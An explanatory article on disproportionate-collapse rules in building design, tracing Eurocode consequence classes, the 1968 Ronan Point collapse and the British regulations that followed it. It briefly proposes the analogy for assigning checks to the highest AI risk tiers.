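# Disproportionate-collapse rules for buildings: how the method changes with consequence class, and what that suggests for the highest AI risk tiers

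## What is disproportionate collapse, and why does extra strength alone not prevent it?

Disproportionate collapse is a building collapse much larger than the damage that started it would justify. If a gas explosion blows out one wall of one flat, that is a local accident. If the flats above fall because that wall held them up, and their weight brings down the floors below, the collapse is disproportionate. Much the same thing happened in 1968 at Ronan Point, a London tower block, and Britain responded with rules to limit the spread of damage. European standards later adopted the idea. As the potential harm from a failure grows, these rules change the kind of check a designer must make. Requiring more strength would be easier, but it would not address the dangers that ordinary structural design leaves out.

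### How ordinary design provides safety

Engineers in most of Europe work to the Eurocodes, a family of standards from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. CEN's *Eurocode* (2002), the volume on which the others rest, provides safety margins through partial factors. (CEN's *Eurocode* (2020) is a draft of its successor.) The designer starts with a characteristic value for each load and each material strength. For wind or snow, the characteristic load has a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any one year, or about once in fifty years. The characteristic strength is normally one that 5 per cent of specimens would fail to reach. The designer then multiplies the loads by factors above one and divides the strengths by other factors above one. The member passes if its reduced strength still exceeds the increased load.

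Designers usually multiply the weight of the building itself by a factor of 1.35 and variable loads, such as people, furniture and wind, by 1.5. Suppose an office floor weighs 5 kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²; one kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms) and has a characteristic variable load of 3 kN/m². These add up to 8 kN/m², but the designer checks the floor for 1.35 × 5 + 1.5 × 3 = 11.25 kN/m².

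A safety margin is extra strength that covers uncertainty in a known quantity. Engineers can't predict the exact load on a particular office floor, but they have enough records of floor loads and tests of steel to estimate how far real values stray from expected ones. CEN expresses the resulting safety as a reliability index, β. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a higher index means a rarer failure. For ordinary homes and offices, CEN recommends an index of at least 4.7 over one year, which corresponds to a yearly failure probability of at most about 1.3 in a million.

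The method has worked well against ordinary loads. *Hierarchical structures for a robustness-oriented capacity design* (Masoero, Wittel and colleagues, 2018) attributes only an extremely small fraction of collapses to heavy ordinary loads acting on a weak building. It attributes most collapses to events outside standard design: gross errors by designers or builders, disregard of the rules, and rare loads such as fires, impacts and explosions. The paper gives this as background to computer simulations and includes no count, so it is better read as the common view among specialists than as a measurement.

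### Accidents and the spread of damage

The Eurocodes use "action" as the general word for a load. An accidental action, such as a gas explosion or a lorry running into a column, is usually short, large, and unlikely to affect a given structure during its design life. Masoero and colleagues call these events "identified" if there are statistics on them. Unidentified events, such as gross errors or terrorist attacks, have no known frequency or intensity. Engineers cannot apply a partial factor to these because there is no characteristic value to multiply.

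CEN's 2002 standard sets a general requirement that explosions, impacts and the consequences of human error must not damage a structure to an extent disproportionate to the original cause. CEN's *Eurocode 1* (2006), the part of the series that deals with accidental actions, calls a structure's ability to meet this requirement robustness. For example, an explosion may destroy a wall of a robust building, but it must not bring down the ten storeys above that wall.

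The 2006 standard does not specifically deal with terrorism or war. *The Robustness Requirement*, an annex to the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), leaves out both on the ground that a suitable attack can defeat any design.

Engineers often use "progressive collapse" for the same events as "disproportionate collapse". Strictly, a collapse is progressive when one member fails, its load moves to the next member, and that one fails too. It is disproportionate when its size is out of proportion to the cause. Most such collapses are both, but either can happen without the other. If a lorry knocks away the only column under a canopy, the whole canopy falls, which is disproportionate even though the failure didn't spread from member to member. A very large explosion may set off a progressive collapse that crosses two bays of a warehouse and stops there, which is roughly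 the damage one would expect from such a blast.

### Three factors in the probability of a large collapse

For a single hazard, the yearly probability of a large collapse is a product:

P(large collapse) = P(hazard) × P(local damage, given the hazard) × P(spread, given the damage)

The Eurocode's full risk formula adds up many hazards and weights them by their consequences, but the short version is enough to show which terms different measures affect.

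In an invented example, a block of flats has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a serious gas explosion. An explosion has a 0.1 chance of destroying a load-bearing wall, and losing the wall has a 0.5 chance of leading to a large collapse as the damage spreads. The annual chance of such a collapse is therefore 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or five in a million. That is very small for one block, but a country with 10,000 such blocks could expect a large collapse about once every twenty years.

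JCSS lists five strategies against accidental loads. Designers can prevent the event, protect the structure from its effects, make the structure strong enough to withstand it, limit the damage that follows, or reduce the consequences of failure. Reducing the consequences, for example through quicker evacuation, saves lives without changing the probability of collapse. Each of the other four strategies acts on one of the three factors. The table uses invented changes to show what they might do to the invented block.

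| Measure | Factor that it lowers | Change | Yearly probability of large collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No gas supply to the flats | Hazard | 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Light panels that blow out and release the pressure | Local damage | 0.1 to 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Far stronger load-bearing walls | Local damage | 0.1 to 0.02 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ties between members, or other routes for the load | Spread | 0.5 to 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

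The last row would look less impressive with other numbers, but the measure it describes protects against more causes of damage. Removing the gas supply doesn't protect against a lorry hitting the building, and a blow-out panel doesn't protect against a badly made joint, but a structure that can bridge over a missing wall has some protection whatever removed the wall.

This matters because nobody can list every hazard. According to JCSS, a designer would ideally simulate every accident scenario, work out the damage and casualties, and compare measures by cost, but this procedure is extremely complicated and does not work for hazards that nobody can foresee. Simpler procedures therefore do not consider what causes the damage. One requires ductility (the capacity to deform a long way before breaking) and ties (continuous members or bars that hold the parts of a building together). In another,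 called notional removal, the designer assumes that some event has left a beam or column with almost no strength, and checks that the rest of the structure can carry normal loads until repairs are complete.

### A larger margin or a different check

Codes grade buildings by the harm their failure would do. CEN's 2002 standard has three consequence classes. The lowest covers greenhouses and farm buildings that people do not normally enter, the middle covers homes and offices, and the highest covers grandstands and places such as large concert halls. The European robustness rules split the middle class in two, giving classes 1, 2a, 2b and 3.

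The simplest way to use such a grade is to turn it into a number. Under the 2002 standard, designers can multiply the load factors by K_FI, which is 1.1 for the highest class. The recommended reliability index over one year also rises from 4.7 to 5.2, which lowers the probability of failure from about 1.3 in a million to 1 in 10 million. This makes buildings much safer against wind, snow and crowds at a moderate cost.

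The multiplier, K_FI, does very little for accidents. Under the standard, it applies only to checks for normal use, and the load factors in accidental situations are 1.0 for every class. But a wall that is ten per cent stronger against wind is also ten per cent stronger against an explosion, so the side benefit is worth calculating.

Suppose an outer wall panel is 3 metres wide and 2.5 metres high, on a site where the characteristic wind pressure is 1 kN/m² (another round, invented figure). With the factor of 1.5, the panel must resist 1.5 kN/m², a total push of about 11 kN, or the weight of a little over a tonne. K_FI raises the requirement to 1.65 kN/m². For the explosion, the example uses 34 kN/m², the notional pressure that CEN recommends in its 2006 standard for checking the most important members of a building. The push on the panel is then 255 kN, the weight of about 26 tonnes. The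 extra 0.15 kN/m² from K_FI is less than half of one per cent of the 32.5 kN/m² gap between the original wind requirement and the explosion pressure.

The real panel would be stronger than its design value, because the designer also assumes a reduced material strength. If it can take twice its design value, it fails at 3 kN/m² without the multiplier and 3.3 kN/m² with it. The extra ten per cent then saves the wall only if the explosion's peak pressure falls between those two figures.

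The extra margin is also too small to let the surviving members make up for a lost column, as the office floor shows. Suppose a beam runs unbroken over three columns and an accident takes out the middle one. The beam now spans twice the distance, and because bending grows with the square of the span, the same load bends it four times as hard. An office is rarely full at the moment of an accident, so the designer can assume a lighter load of the whole weight of the floor plus half the variable load, or 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 kN/m². Four times that is 26 kN/m², which is 2.3 times the 11.25 kN/m² of the original design. With K_FI the beam would still need 2.1 times its design capacity, before any allowance for the jolt of a sudden loss. In a concrete beam, the main reinforcing steel over a column lies near the top, where the beam stretches. Once the column has gone, the beam sags at that point and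 needs its steel at the bottom, so ten per cent more steel in the top does not help.

At the normal index, the two kinds of risk add up to 6.3 in a million per year, with 1.3 from ordinary loads and 5 from the hypothetical explosion. Moving to the highest reliability class cuts the ordinary-load risk to 0.1 and the total to 5.1. Keeping the normal index but cutting the chance of spread from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the total to 1.8. The comparison is crude, because the index applies to single members and the explosion figures are made up. The conclusion that limiting spread helps more than adding strength depends on accidents causing more of the large collapses than ordinary loads do, which is what Masoero and colleagues maintain.

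Extra strength can still help. A designer can identify the key elements, the members on which the stability of the rest depends, and design each of them for the 34 kN/m². This means adding a new load to the design rather than increasing the wind load. The method suits a few members at most, since JCSS calls making a structure strong enough for accidental loads extremely expensive in most cases.

Danish rules include both approaches. Bygningsreglementet's *Nationalt anneks til Eurocode 0* (2024), the Danish supplement to the 2002 standard, keeps the multiplier of 1.1 for the highest class and also requires designers to document the robustness of buildings in that class. One way is to show that the collapse would stay within set limits if a column or a length of wall were removed. Another is to keep the layout and raise the safety factor on the strength of the key elements by a factor of 1.2.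 The reasoning is that a building with key elements resembles a chain, which breaks at its weakest link, and that stronger links can make the chain as safe as several ropes side by side. The annex nonetheless advises designers to avoid this option where possible. It says that those who do use it should make sure the building really becomes less sensitive to unforeseen loads and defects, for instance through better joints. It adds that neither kind of robustness check is a substitute for preventing gross errors.

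A note in CEN's 2002 standard also states that, for the highest class, other measures are normally preferable to the standard's own multiplier, K_FI. These include design checks and site inspections by an outside organisation, which can find mistakes that applying a load factor would not reveal. For structures that need still more reliability, the standard gives no further number and calls for each one to be considered individually.

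In the 2006 standard, the type of design work depends on the building's class. Buildings in the lowest class need no specific consideration of accidental actions beyond the general rules for stability and robustness. In the middle class, the designer may apply prescriptive rules or a simplified analysis. For the highest class, CEN asks for an examination of the specific case, which may require a risk analysis and more refined calculations.

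This order is not obviously right. JCSS recommends the simple approach, which ignores the cause of the damage, for large and unconventional structures because their designers are more likely to miss something. For conventional buildings, it considers it more sensible to study hazards one by one. Many buildings in the highest class are large or unusual, so the two bodies seem to give conflicting advice.

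Companies and legislators who sort AI systems into risk tiers have to decide what to demand of the highest tier. They agree that higher stakes call for more care, but it is harder to decide when a safety check should use a different method as well as a stricter number. Building engineers have used one answer to that question for decades.

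## What happened at Ronan Point, and what did Britain require afterwards?

Ronan Point was a block of 110 council flats in Canning Town, east London. Early on 16 May 1968, about two months after it opened, a gas explosion in one flat on the 18th floor brought down a whole corner of the building. The designers had complied with the building rules of the day, which did not address the spread of damage. By the end of the year the government had issued a temporary standard for similar blocks, and in 1970 it added a permanent rule to the Building Regulations.

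### A tower without a frame

Taylor Woodrow-Anglian built Ronan Point between July 1966 and March 1968, the second of nine towers for the London Borough of Newham. It used the Larsen-Nielsen system, a Danish method in which a factory casts walls and floors as large concrete panels and a small crew assembles them on site. Housing was short after the war, skilled building workers were scarce, and successive governments pushed councils towards factory-made homes. In *The LPS files*, the journalists Apps and Brack trace this policy through documents in the National Archives.

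Ronan Point had 22 storeys of flats on a concrete podium, with no frame. Each load-bearing wall panel carried the walls and floors above it, whereas many tall buildings have a frame of columns and beams that carries the floors even if a wall is removed. Matthews and Reeves, in *Structural assessment of existing large panel system (LPS) dwelling blocks*, call most blocks of Ronan Point's type gravity structures, because their own weight keeps them stable against sideways forces such as wind.

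The floor slabs met the outer load-bearing walls, or flank walls, at a joint that engineers labelled H2. Workers filled it partly with concrete poured on site and partly with dry-pack, a stiff mortar pushed by hand into a gap about 38 millimetres high. Pearson and Delatte write in *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes* (2005) that the connections relied largely on friction. Friction depends on the weight pressing the parts together, so a joint near the top of a tower holds less firmly than one near the bottom. The flank wall on the 18th floor had four storeys above it and the lowest H2 joint had 21, so only about a fifth as much weight held the upper joint in place. An explosion also pushes the ceiling upwards, which takes some of that weight off the joint while the blast is pushing the wall outwards.

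Accounts differ on how tall such a building should have been. Pearson and Delatte write that the system was meant for six storeys. Apps and Brack found a 1962 draft report in which London County Council officials called the method satisfactory for up to 11 storeys and expected taller blocks to need more rigidity. An editor had crossed out the remark about taller blocks. Ronan Point had 22 storeys, twice the higher figure.

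### The collapse

At about 5.45 in the morning Ivy Hodge, the tenant of flat 90, went to her kitchen to make tea. The public inquiry under the lawyer Hugh Griffiths concluded that her match ignited gas that had leaked from the connection to her cooker. *What went wrong and why* (1968), a summary of the inquiry's report in the trade magazine Building, traces the leak to a faulty nut at the end of a flexible hose. According to a case study from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, investigators tested a copy of the nut, which broke under a pull of 15.6 kN. The hose would have given way at 1.6 kN, so a tug on it could not have broken a sound nut. The investigators assumed that somebody had cracked the nut earlier by overtightening it.

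The explosion blew out the non-load-bearing outer walls of the kitchen and the load-bearing flank wall of the living room and bedroom. The floor slabs at that corner of the 19th floor lost their support and fell, followed by the walls and floors above, up to the roof. The weight and impact of this debris then broke the floors below one after another, down to the podium.

The collapse therefore spread up the building before it spread down. Robert Hartland, an engineer who gave evidence to the inquiry, thought it was practical to protect the floors below a failure. *Building* reported that he thought it was harder to stop a collapse above the explosion, which would take extra money and time.

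Flat 90 was a particularly bad place for structural damage, for reasons the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the government's building laboratory, explains in *The structure of Ronan Point and other Taylor Woodrow–Anglian buildings* (1985). Damage high in a tower leaves fewer routes by which loads can move into neighbouring walls, and damage at a corner leaves fewer still. Damage right at the top matters less, because there is little weight above to fall. Flat 90 was a corner flat with four storeys above it, so it had few alternative routes and a good deal of weight overhead.

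BRE also separates the energy that starts such a collapse from the energy that drives it. The gas explosion removed the wall, and the building's own weight then caused the rest of the damage. A small explosion can therefore cause a large collapse, and BRE concluded that no simple design approach deals with both the local damage and its spread.

Four people died in the collapse, though the count changed in the first weeks and still varies between sources. Hansard (1968) records the Home Secretary telling Parliament on the day of the collapse that three people were dead, 11 were injured and some residents were still missing. In June, Building's *Miss Ivy Hodge, 56, put the kettle on* (1968) reported five dead. The historian Ewen, in *Before Grenfell*, counts four killed and 17 injured, and says a fifth resident later died in hospital of her injuries. Apps and Brack also give five deaths and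 17 other people injured, while Pearson and Delatte include the fifth victim among the 17. Some accounts treat her death as not directly related to the accident, which is why many give the total as four.

The death toll could easily have been far higher. On most floors the collapse took the living rooms and left the bedrooms, where nearly everyone was asleep, and three of the four flats directly above flat 90 were empty. Bedrooms fell only from the 17th floor upwards, and all four immediate deaths occurred there. BRE estimates that the collapse affected about 9 per cent of the building's volume. An average flat took up a little under 1 per cent, so the damage was about ten times the size of the flat where it began.

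### How strong was the explosion?

The contractor at first blamed an explosion of 600 pounds per square inch, or about 4,100 kN/m². A gas explosion in a flat could not have reached that pressure. BRE puts the maximum at about 700 kN/m² for an ideal mixture of gas and air in a completely closed room, and real rooms have windows that break and let the pressure out.

The physical evidence pointed to a much smaller explosion. Hodge survived with minor burns and undamaged hearing, which suggested a pressure below 70 kN/m². Tests on objects from her kitchen gave the same upper limit. According to Apps and Brack, engineers eventually settled on an estimate of about 3 pounds per square inch, or 21 kN/m².

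The walls could withstand little more pressure than that, and perhaps much less. UNC Charlotte's case study gives estimates of only 1.7 kN/m² to move the kitchen and living-room walls and 21 kN/m² to move the exterior wall. Tests by the Building Research Station (BRE's predecessor) and Imperial College suggested that 19.3 kN/m² could displace the walls. A comment piece in Inside Housing cites a lower result from a full-size test in August 1968, when the H2 joint failed at 1.8 pounds per square inch, or about 12 kN/m². Pugsley, the engineer on the inquiry's panel, distrusted the Imperial College result and had ordered this test.

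BRE reports that the judge in a 1970s trial put the explosion's equivalent pressure much higher, at 84 kN/m², and that the appeal judgment described the explosion as unusually violent for a home. The difference matters a great deal when deciding how strong to make a wall, since one designed for 30 kN/m² would survive an explosion at 21 kN/m² but not one at 84 kN/m². It matters less to how far a collapse spreads, because at either pressure the wall at Ronan Point would have failed and the storeys above would have needed other support.

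There is also some doubt about what set off the gas. Sam Webb, an architect who gave evidence to the inquiry and campaigned for decades for residents of panel blocks, suspected that an electrical fault in the underfloor heating caused a small explosion, that this caused the gas leak, and that a second explosion brought down the wall. Apps and Brack found that 18 residents had reported two explosions, and that nobody followed up a consulting engineer's questions about strange electricity readings in the flat. If Webb was right, the neighbour who fitted the cooker had nothing to do with the accident, but the building was just as weak.

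### What the Griffiths inquiry found

Griffiths conducted the inquiry with two professors, Sir Alfred Pugsley and Sir Owen Saunders. When the government published their report on 6 November 1968, Anthony Greenwood, the housing minister, summarised it for Parliament. The inquiry found that the building's behaviour was inherent in its design, not the result of faulty workmanship (Hansard, 1968). Designers could avoid such a collapse by putting enough steel in the joints to tie the panels together, and by arranging the walls so that loads had another path to the ground if one part failed. The inquiry saw no reason to ban large panels, or gas in blocks that were safe against progressive collapse.

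Much of the criticism concerned the rules and the people who relied on them. Griffiths and his colleagues wrote of a "blind spot" among those who worked with this type of construction, and thought it wrong to blame the designers alone. The designers had believed that a building that complied with the regulations and codes must be safe. But the regulations had only a general clause on structural performance, which did not mention progressive collapse, and there was no code of practice for factory-made buildings. The National Building Agency, set up by the government to advise on such systems, had received the Larsen-Nielsen drawings in 1964. Apps and Brack report that it issued certificates without considering progressive collapse.

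The inquiry was also worried about wind. The designers had used a 1952 code and allowed for winds of 63 miles per hour. The inquiry expected a wind of 105 miles per hour about once in sixty years at a height of 200 feet. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so the stronger wind would push and pull 2.8 times as hard. The inquiry feared that the suction might open the joints and have much the same effect as the explosion.

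Later work suggested that the danger from wind was smaller than it had seemed. In December 1968 a minister told Parliament that new research might show the risk from wind to be small compared with that from explosion (Hansard, 1968). In 1985 BRE used a newer code to recalculate the total wind force on the long face of the tower and got 1.56 meganewtons, the same figure as in the designers' original calculations. A more refined method, which allowed for the building's sway, gave a force 26 per cent higher, still within the usual safety factor. The newer codes did require designers to allow for higher local pressures on the cladding, especially near corners. The old wind data were therefore a fault in the rules, but they did not cause the collapse and were probably less of a threat to the whole tower than the inquiry believed.

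### Design fault and construction fault

Newham emptied Ronan Point in 1984, after residents and engineers found gaps between the floors and the outer panels. In 1986, at Webb's insistence, workers took the tower apart floor by floor so that the joints could be examined. Webb had expected bad workmanship but was shocked by its scale, saying that not a single joint was correct. The builders had left fixing straps loose. They had also failed to wind down the levelling nuts, so bolts carried loads that should have passed through mortar. Some H2 joints had less than half the specified mortar, and investigators found rubbish and newspaper where there should have been concrete.

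Other buildings had these defects too. In February 1964 a technician from the Building Research Station visited a panel block under construction in Rugby and found four or five inadequate joints on a single floor. The Station never passed the technician's two-page note to the ministry, and Apps and Brack later found it in the National Archives. BRE's 1987 survey, *The structural adequacy and durability of large panel system dwellings*, reports departures from the original designs in many kinds of panel block, with no pattern that would let an owner predict them.

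Poor joints made it easier for an explosion to push out a wall, which raised the probability of local damage in the earlier formula. The design raised the probability of spread, because without ties or alternative supports the floors above would fall once the wall was gone. Perfect mortar might have kept the wall in place against a weaker explosion, but it could not have held up the 19th floor without the wall. This supports the inquiry's view that the design was responsible for the extent of the collapse, even though the dismantling revealed far worse workmanship than the inquiry had described.

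The design and workmanship faults can't be fully separated, because the design encouraged the bad workmanship. BRE notes that the H2 joint was difficult to build, whereas the joint at the internal walls was easier to fill and generally well made. Poor mortar was also dangerous even without an explosion. BRE calculated in 1985 that the safety margin at the ends of the lower flank walls was unacceptable under ordinary loads, although the tower had shown no sign of distress in 16 years of service. That problem called for repair or strengthening, and adding an alternative route for the load would have been only one way to do that.

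BRE cites a paragraph of the inquiry's published report that uses the H2 joint as an example of substandard work. UNC Charlotte's case study says officials hid the poor workmanship from the public in 1968, which is too strong as a description of the inquiry.

### The circulars of 1968

In August 1968, before it had the full report, the government advised councils to cut off the gas to about 50 blocks that seemed to have the same weakness. In November the Ministry of Housing and Local Government issued Circular 62/68, which it later supplemented with Circular 71/68. Councils had to appraise every block over six storeys that used large concrete panels for its load-bearing walls or floors. Greenwood expected them to look at perhaps 200 blocks.

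The circulars offered two ways to make a block acceptable. An engineer could assume that a critical section of load-bearing wall had disappeared, and show that the loads had another path to the ground. Or the engineer could give the building enough strength and continuity to remain stable under the forces of an explosion. For blocks with gas, the ministry treated these forces as equivalent to a steady pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, or 34 kN/m². For blocks without gas, it halved the pressure to 17 kN/m². The same standards applied to new designs until the government could revise the Building Regulations.

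Councils still had to strengthen blocks after removing the gas supply. In June 1969 a member of Parliament asked the ministry to exempt blocks of up to eight storeys that had never had gas. The minister refused, saying that councils had a responsibility to their tenants (Hansard, 1969). The government's reasons for considering more than gas included wind and fire.

### Where the 34 kN/m² came from

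The pressure in an explosion rises and falls quickly and varies across a room. Engineers replaced it with an equivalent static pressure, which is steady and uniform, so that they could use ordinary calculations. According to BRE, the ministry had no clear objective data, so it chose 34 kN/m² as a practical target. The table compares this figure with other pressures relevant to the choice.

| Pressure | kN/m² | Relative to 34 kN/m² |
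|---|---|---|
| Failure of the H2 joint in the test of August 1968 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Typical upward failure of a ceiling slab at Ronan Point | 17 | 0.5 |
| Level that gas explosions in buildings rarely exceed | 20 | 0.6 |
| Engineers' estimate for the Ronan Point explosion | 21 | 0.6 |
| Finding of the trial judge in the 1970s | 84 | 2.5 |
| Theoretical maximum in a completely closed room | 700 | 21 |

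The figure covers most domestic gas explosions with some margin, but not the worst ones. BRE considered it extremely impractical to design homes for the theoretical maximum, so choosing any figure meant weighing lives and property against cost.

The lower standard of 17 kN/m² was roughly the pressure at which the ceiling slabs at Ronan Point would fail upwards. A higher standard would have required new floor slabs, so the strength of the existing buildings helped to set the target. Removing piped gas was supposed to make up for the lower standard.

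In 1984 the consultants Thomas Akroyd proposed strengthening Ronan Point to withstand about 68 kN/m², because nobody could stop tenants from bringing in bottled gas. BRE found no evidence for such a figure in normal buildings and preferred to keep the cylinders out. It added that a building designed for twice the pressure may withstand more before local damage occurs, yet be no less likely to suffer a progressive collapse afterwards, because the spread of damage depends on the form of the structure. This is the clearest explanation in the British documents of why a larger margin of strength was not enough.

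European codes still use 34 kN/m² for key elements, more than half a century after the ministry picked that number for lack of data. Its long use shows that designers find it workable, but is not enough by itself to prove that the pressure is right.

### The Fifth Amendment and the five-storey threshold

The permanent rule came in 1970 as the Fifth Amendment to the Building Regulations. It covered all buildings of five or more storeys, including steel and concrete frames as well as panel blocks. According to a summary by Arnold Hendry, a specialist in load-bearing walls, quoted in UNC Charlotte's case study, the designer had to show that the structure would remain stable, with a reduced safety factor, after a structural member was removed. The amendment also limited the resulting damage. If removing a member would exceed those limits, the designer had to make that member strong enough to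 withstand 34 kN/m² from any direction.

The circulars had let designers use either method. Under the amendment, they designed for the pressure only where the removal check failed. This order makes sense because the 34 kN/m² figure was uncertain, and its accuracy matters for a building that relies on one very strong wall but not for one that can survive the loss of any single wall.

For a load-bearing wall, the designer had to check the building with a length of wall removed, up to 2.25 times the storey height. Storeys at Ronan Point were about 2.5 metres high, so the check would have removed about 5.6 metres. That is almost two of the three panels in the 8.6-metre flank wall, and without them the floors above would have fallen, as they did in 1968. The wall would also have failed the alternative requirement, which was to withstand 34 kN/m², because tests and estimates suggest it could take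 only 12 to 21 kN/m².

The choice of five storeys had less justification. The inquiry and the circulars had concentrated on existing blocks over six storeys. A later government review, DTLR's *Guidance on Robustness and Provision Against Accidental Actions*, includes notes of a 1999 seminar at which Dr Walley recalled that buildings of five storeys and above generally had lift shafts. That is one person's memory thirty years later, but nobody at the seminar offered a risk calculation instead. Walley himself suggested going back to the origins of the limit.

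In their review, the consultants called the five-storey threshold arbitrary because it took no account of a building's floor area, occupancy, use, or structural sensitivity to progressive collapse. A five-storey block with ten flats had to comply, while a four-storey department store with a thousand customers did not. Leaving out low buildings was partly defensible, since BRE had advised in 1987 that panel blocks of fewer than five storeys would be robust enough if they had proper stability under normal loads. The government dropped the threshold in 2004.

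### Ties as a third route

Checking a design by removing walls on paper takes time, and few designers want to calculate the effects of an explosion. The committees that wrote the codes for individual materials offered a simpler method. The 1972 concrete code, CP110, used the 34 kN/m² figure as a basis for recommendations on ties, which gave designers a set procedure to follow.

A rough calculation shows how strong a tie must be to resist a given pressure. On a wall 2.5 metres high, 34 kN/m² pushes outwards with 85 kN per metre of the wall's length. The joints at the top and bottom each take half, about 42.5 kN per metre, which is the weight of more than four tonnes. Steel with a strength of 460 N/mm² needs a cross-section of 92 mm² to carry that load. One 12 mm bar in each metre of wall is enough if the builder anchors it properly at both ends. This removes the weakness of the friction joints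 at Ronan Point, which depended on the weight above them.

Ties can also help after a wall has gone. UNC Charlotte's case study summarises American guidelines from the same period, which give ties in each direction a different function. Vertical ties let a panel hang from the panels above. Ties across the building let neighbouring walls act as brackets over the gap, while ties along the floors and around their edges hold the slabs together. BRE nevertheless classes ties mainly as adding strength, because they raise the load at which serious damage begins. Ties therefore affect both the local damage and its spread, though the calculation above covers only the local damage.

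By the time of the government's review, official guidance ranked the design methods in order of preference. A designer who provided effective horizontal and vertical ties needed to do nothing more. Where vertical ties weren't feasible, the designer removed each untied member in turn and checked that the rest of the structure could bridge the gap. If it couldn't, the designer had to strengthen the member for the accidental load. In 1968 designers had to choose between two demanding calculations, but by the time of the review they only had to detail the steel correctly for most buildings.

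However, a designer can provide the prescribed ties without considering how the particular building would behave, whereas a removal check makes the designer consider it. Engineers, architects and building inspectors whom the consultants interviewed for the review mentioned a related problem: when different firms designed different parts of a building, sometimes no one was responsible for the stability of the whole.

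### The objection of 1969

Not all structural engineers welcomed the Fifth Amendment. In *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969), the Institution of Structural Engineers, their professional body, objected that the ministry had taken the inquiry's evidence on gas explosions "so literally" as a basis for changing the regulations. It argued that a multi-storey framed building should cope with unpredictable loads if its designers and builders had properly followed the existing rules. Nobody had yet measured those loads or shown statistically that they were a real risk.

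The Institution had a good case on the numbers. BRE later conceded that the ministry had set the pressure without firm data. BRE also wrote in 1985 that Ronan Point was the world's only recorded progressive collapse of a high-rise panel building in service, despite many explosions, impacts and fires in such buildings. The ministry had based a rule for all types of building above a certain height on a single accident in a panel building.

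The Institution's confidence in the existing rules was harder to defend, because Ronan Point had complied with them and the inquiry had just warned against treating compliance as proof of safety. The Institution could answer that a frame behaves differently from a stack of panels. The later review lends this some support, since several interviewees volunteered that framed buildings are not very sensitive to progressive collapse, but these were opinions from a small, informal survey.

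After monitoring building collapses for many years, the government department concluded that the requirement and its guidance had "generally fulfilled its intended purpose". The review's consultants acknowledged that data on collapses were too sparse for statistical analysis, so the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They estimated that the rule protected about 1 million residents and 500,000 office workers and prevented one or two deaths a year.

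That last estimate is difficult to reproduce. The consultants used a fatal accident rate of 0.002 for building collapse, which is normally measured in deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. If all 1.5 million people spent every hour of the year in their buildings, that rate would give about 0.25 deaths a year. It is also unclear why a rate of deaths from collapse should equal the number of deaths a rule prevents.

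The record of panel blocks looks more impressive, at least at first. Britain began building high blocks with large panels in 1958 and had one progressive collapse in the first ten years. In 1987 BRE reported no major structural failure of a panel building since the strengthening programme that followed Ronan Point. If such collapses happened at random about once a decade, the chance of going 19 years without one would be about 15 per cent. By 2025, when Apps and Brack found that there had been no other fatal collapse, the gap had grown to 57 years, and the chance of a gap that long at the same rate is about 1 in 300.

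The risk probably did fall, but the Fifth Amendment was only partly responsible. Most of the surviving blocks date from the 1960s, so they were subject to the circulars rather than the amendment. Councils also removed gas from many blocks and demolished others, although hundreds remain in use. Most importantly, the record concerns panel buildings, while the Institution's complaint was about framed ones. The evidence supports the decision to change the rules for buildings like Ronan Point. For framed buildings, the better argument in 1969 would have been that a few continuous steel bars are a cheap precaution against a risk nobody could measure.

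## Why did the British rules come to use a different method for each class of building?

In 2004 the government replaced the five-storey limit with a table of building classes and introduced a different method, systematic risk assessment, for the highest class. The work behind this change began in the late 1990s with an attempt to give every building a score. The score never became law, and its calculation did not require a different method for the highest class. The idea of using one came from a European draft standard that Britain had voted against.

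Allott & Lomax, the engineering firm that wrote the review for DTLR, had called the five-storey limit arbitrary, but not in response to a large number of deaths. They thought the rule prevented only one or two deaths a year among the about 1 million residents it protected. They reached that population figure by assuming that 2.5 per cent of England's 20 million households, with 2.2 people in each, lived in buildings tall enough for the rule to apply.

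Roger Pope, an engineer who commented after a government seminar on the proposals in May 1999, pointed out that such a benefit would justify little extra spending. Official documents valued a prevented death at about £800,000, so preventing two deaths and £10 million of damage a year would be worth less than £12 million. Pope guessed that Britain spent about £4 billion a year on the relevant new buildings, which makes the benefit about 0.3 per cent of the cost. The new scheme therefore had to sort buildings better without making many of them more expensive.

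### A score in place of a storey count

Allott & Lomax began with a formula from a 1977 report by CIRIA, a British construction research association, for the probability of failure that society can accept over a building's life:

P = 10⁻⁴ × K_s × n_d / n_r

Here n_d is the design life in years, n_r is the average number of people in or near the building while it is at risk, and K_s is a social factor that is lower where people expect more safety. For an office with 100 people, a design life of 50 years and a K_s of 0.05, the acceptable probability is 2.5 in a million. For a theatre with 1,000 people and a K_s of 0.005, the acceptable probability is a hundred times lower.

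The consultants then rounded these quantities to powers of ten and added up the exponents, which gave a score that a designer could work out in a minute:

Risk Factor = N + E + S − C − D

| Letter | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | People at risk in the building | 0 for a family house, 1 for offices and flats, 2 for public assembly |
| E | People and buildings nearby, judged by height and location | 0 to 1 |
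| S | How seriously society would take the accident | 1.6 for a family house, 2 for offices and industry, 3 for public assembly |
| C | How empty the building is likely to be at the time | 0 if people use it nearly all day and night, 1 for normal hours, 2 if it is mostly empty; 0.5 more for slower loads, such as overloading |
| D | How well the structure can redistribute load and give warning | 0 for a brittle structure that depends on single members, up to 1 for a ductile one with other routes for the load |

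Buildings that scored up to 0.7 were exempt. Category 1 covered scores from 0.7 to 2.0 and required horizontal ties. Category 2 covered scores from 2.0 to 4.0 and kept the existing rules for tall buildings, which included ties, removal checks and key elements. Category 3 covered scores above 4.0 and required the designer to carry out a dynamic analysis, which calculates how a structure moves over time as a load rises and falls.

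Because the letters are exponents, each extra point makes the acceptable probability of failure ten times lower. But the scale was only a ranking, and Allott & Lomax placed the limits where they best matched existing practice. They admitted that the formulation was subjective. Their derivation was also rough, because E multiplies the number of people inside the building, when the number of people nearby should be added to it.

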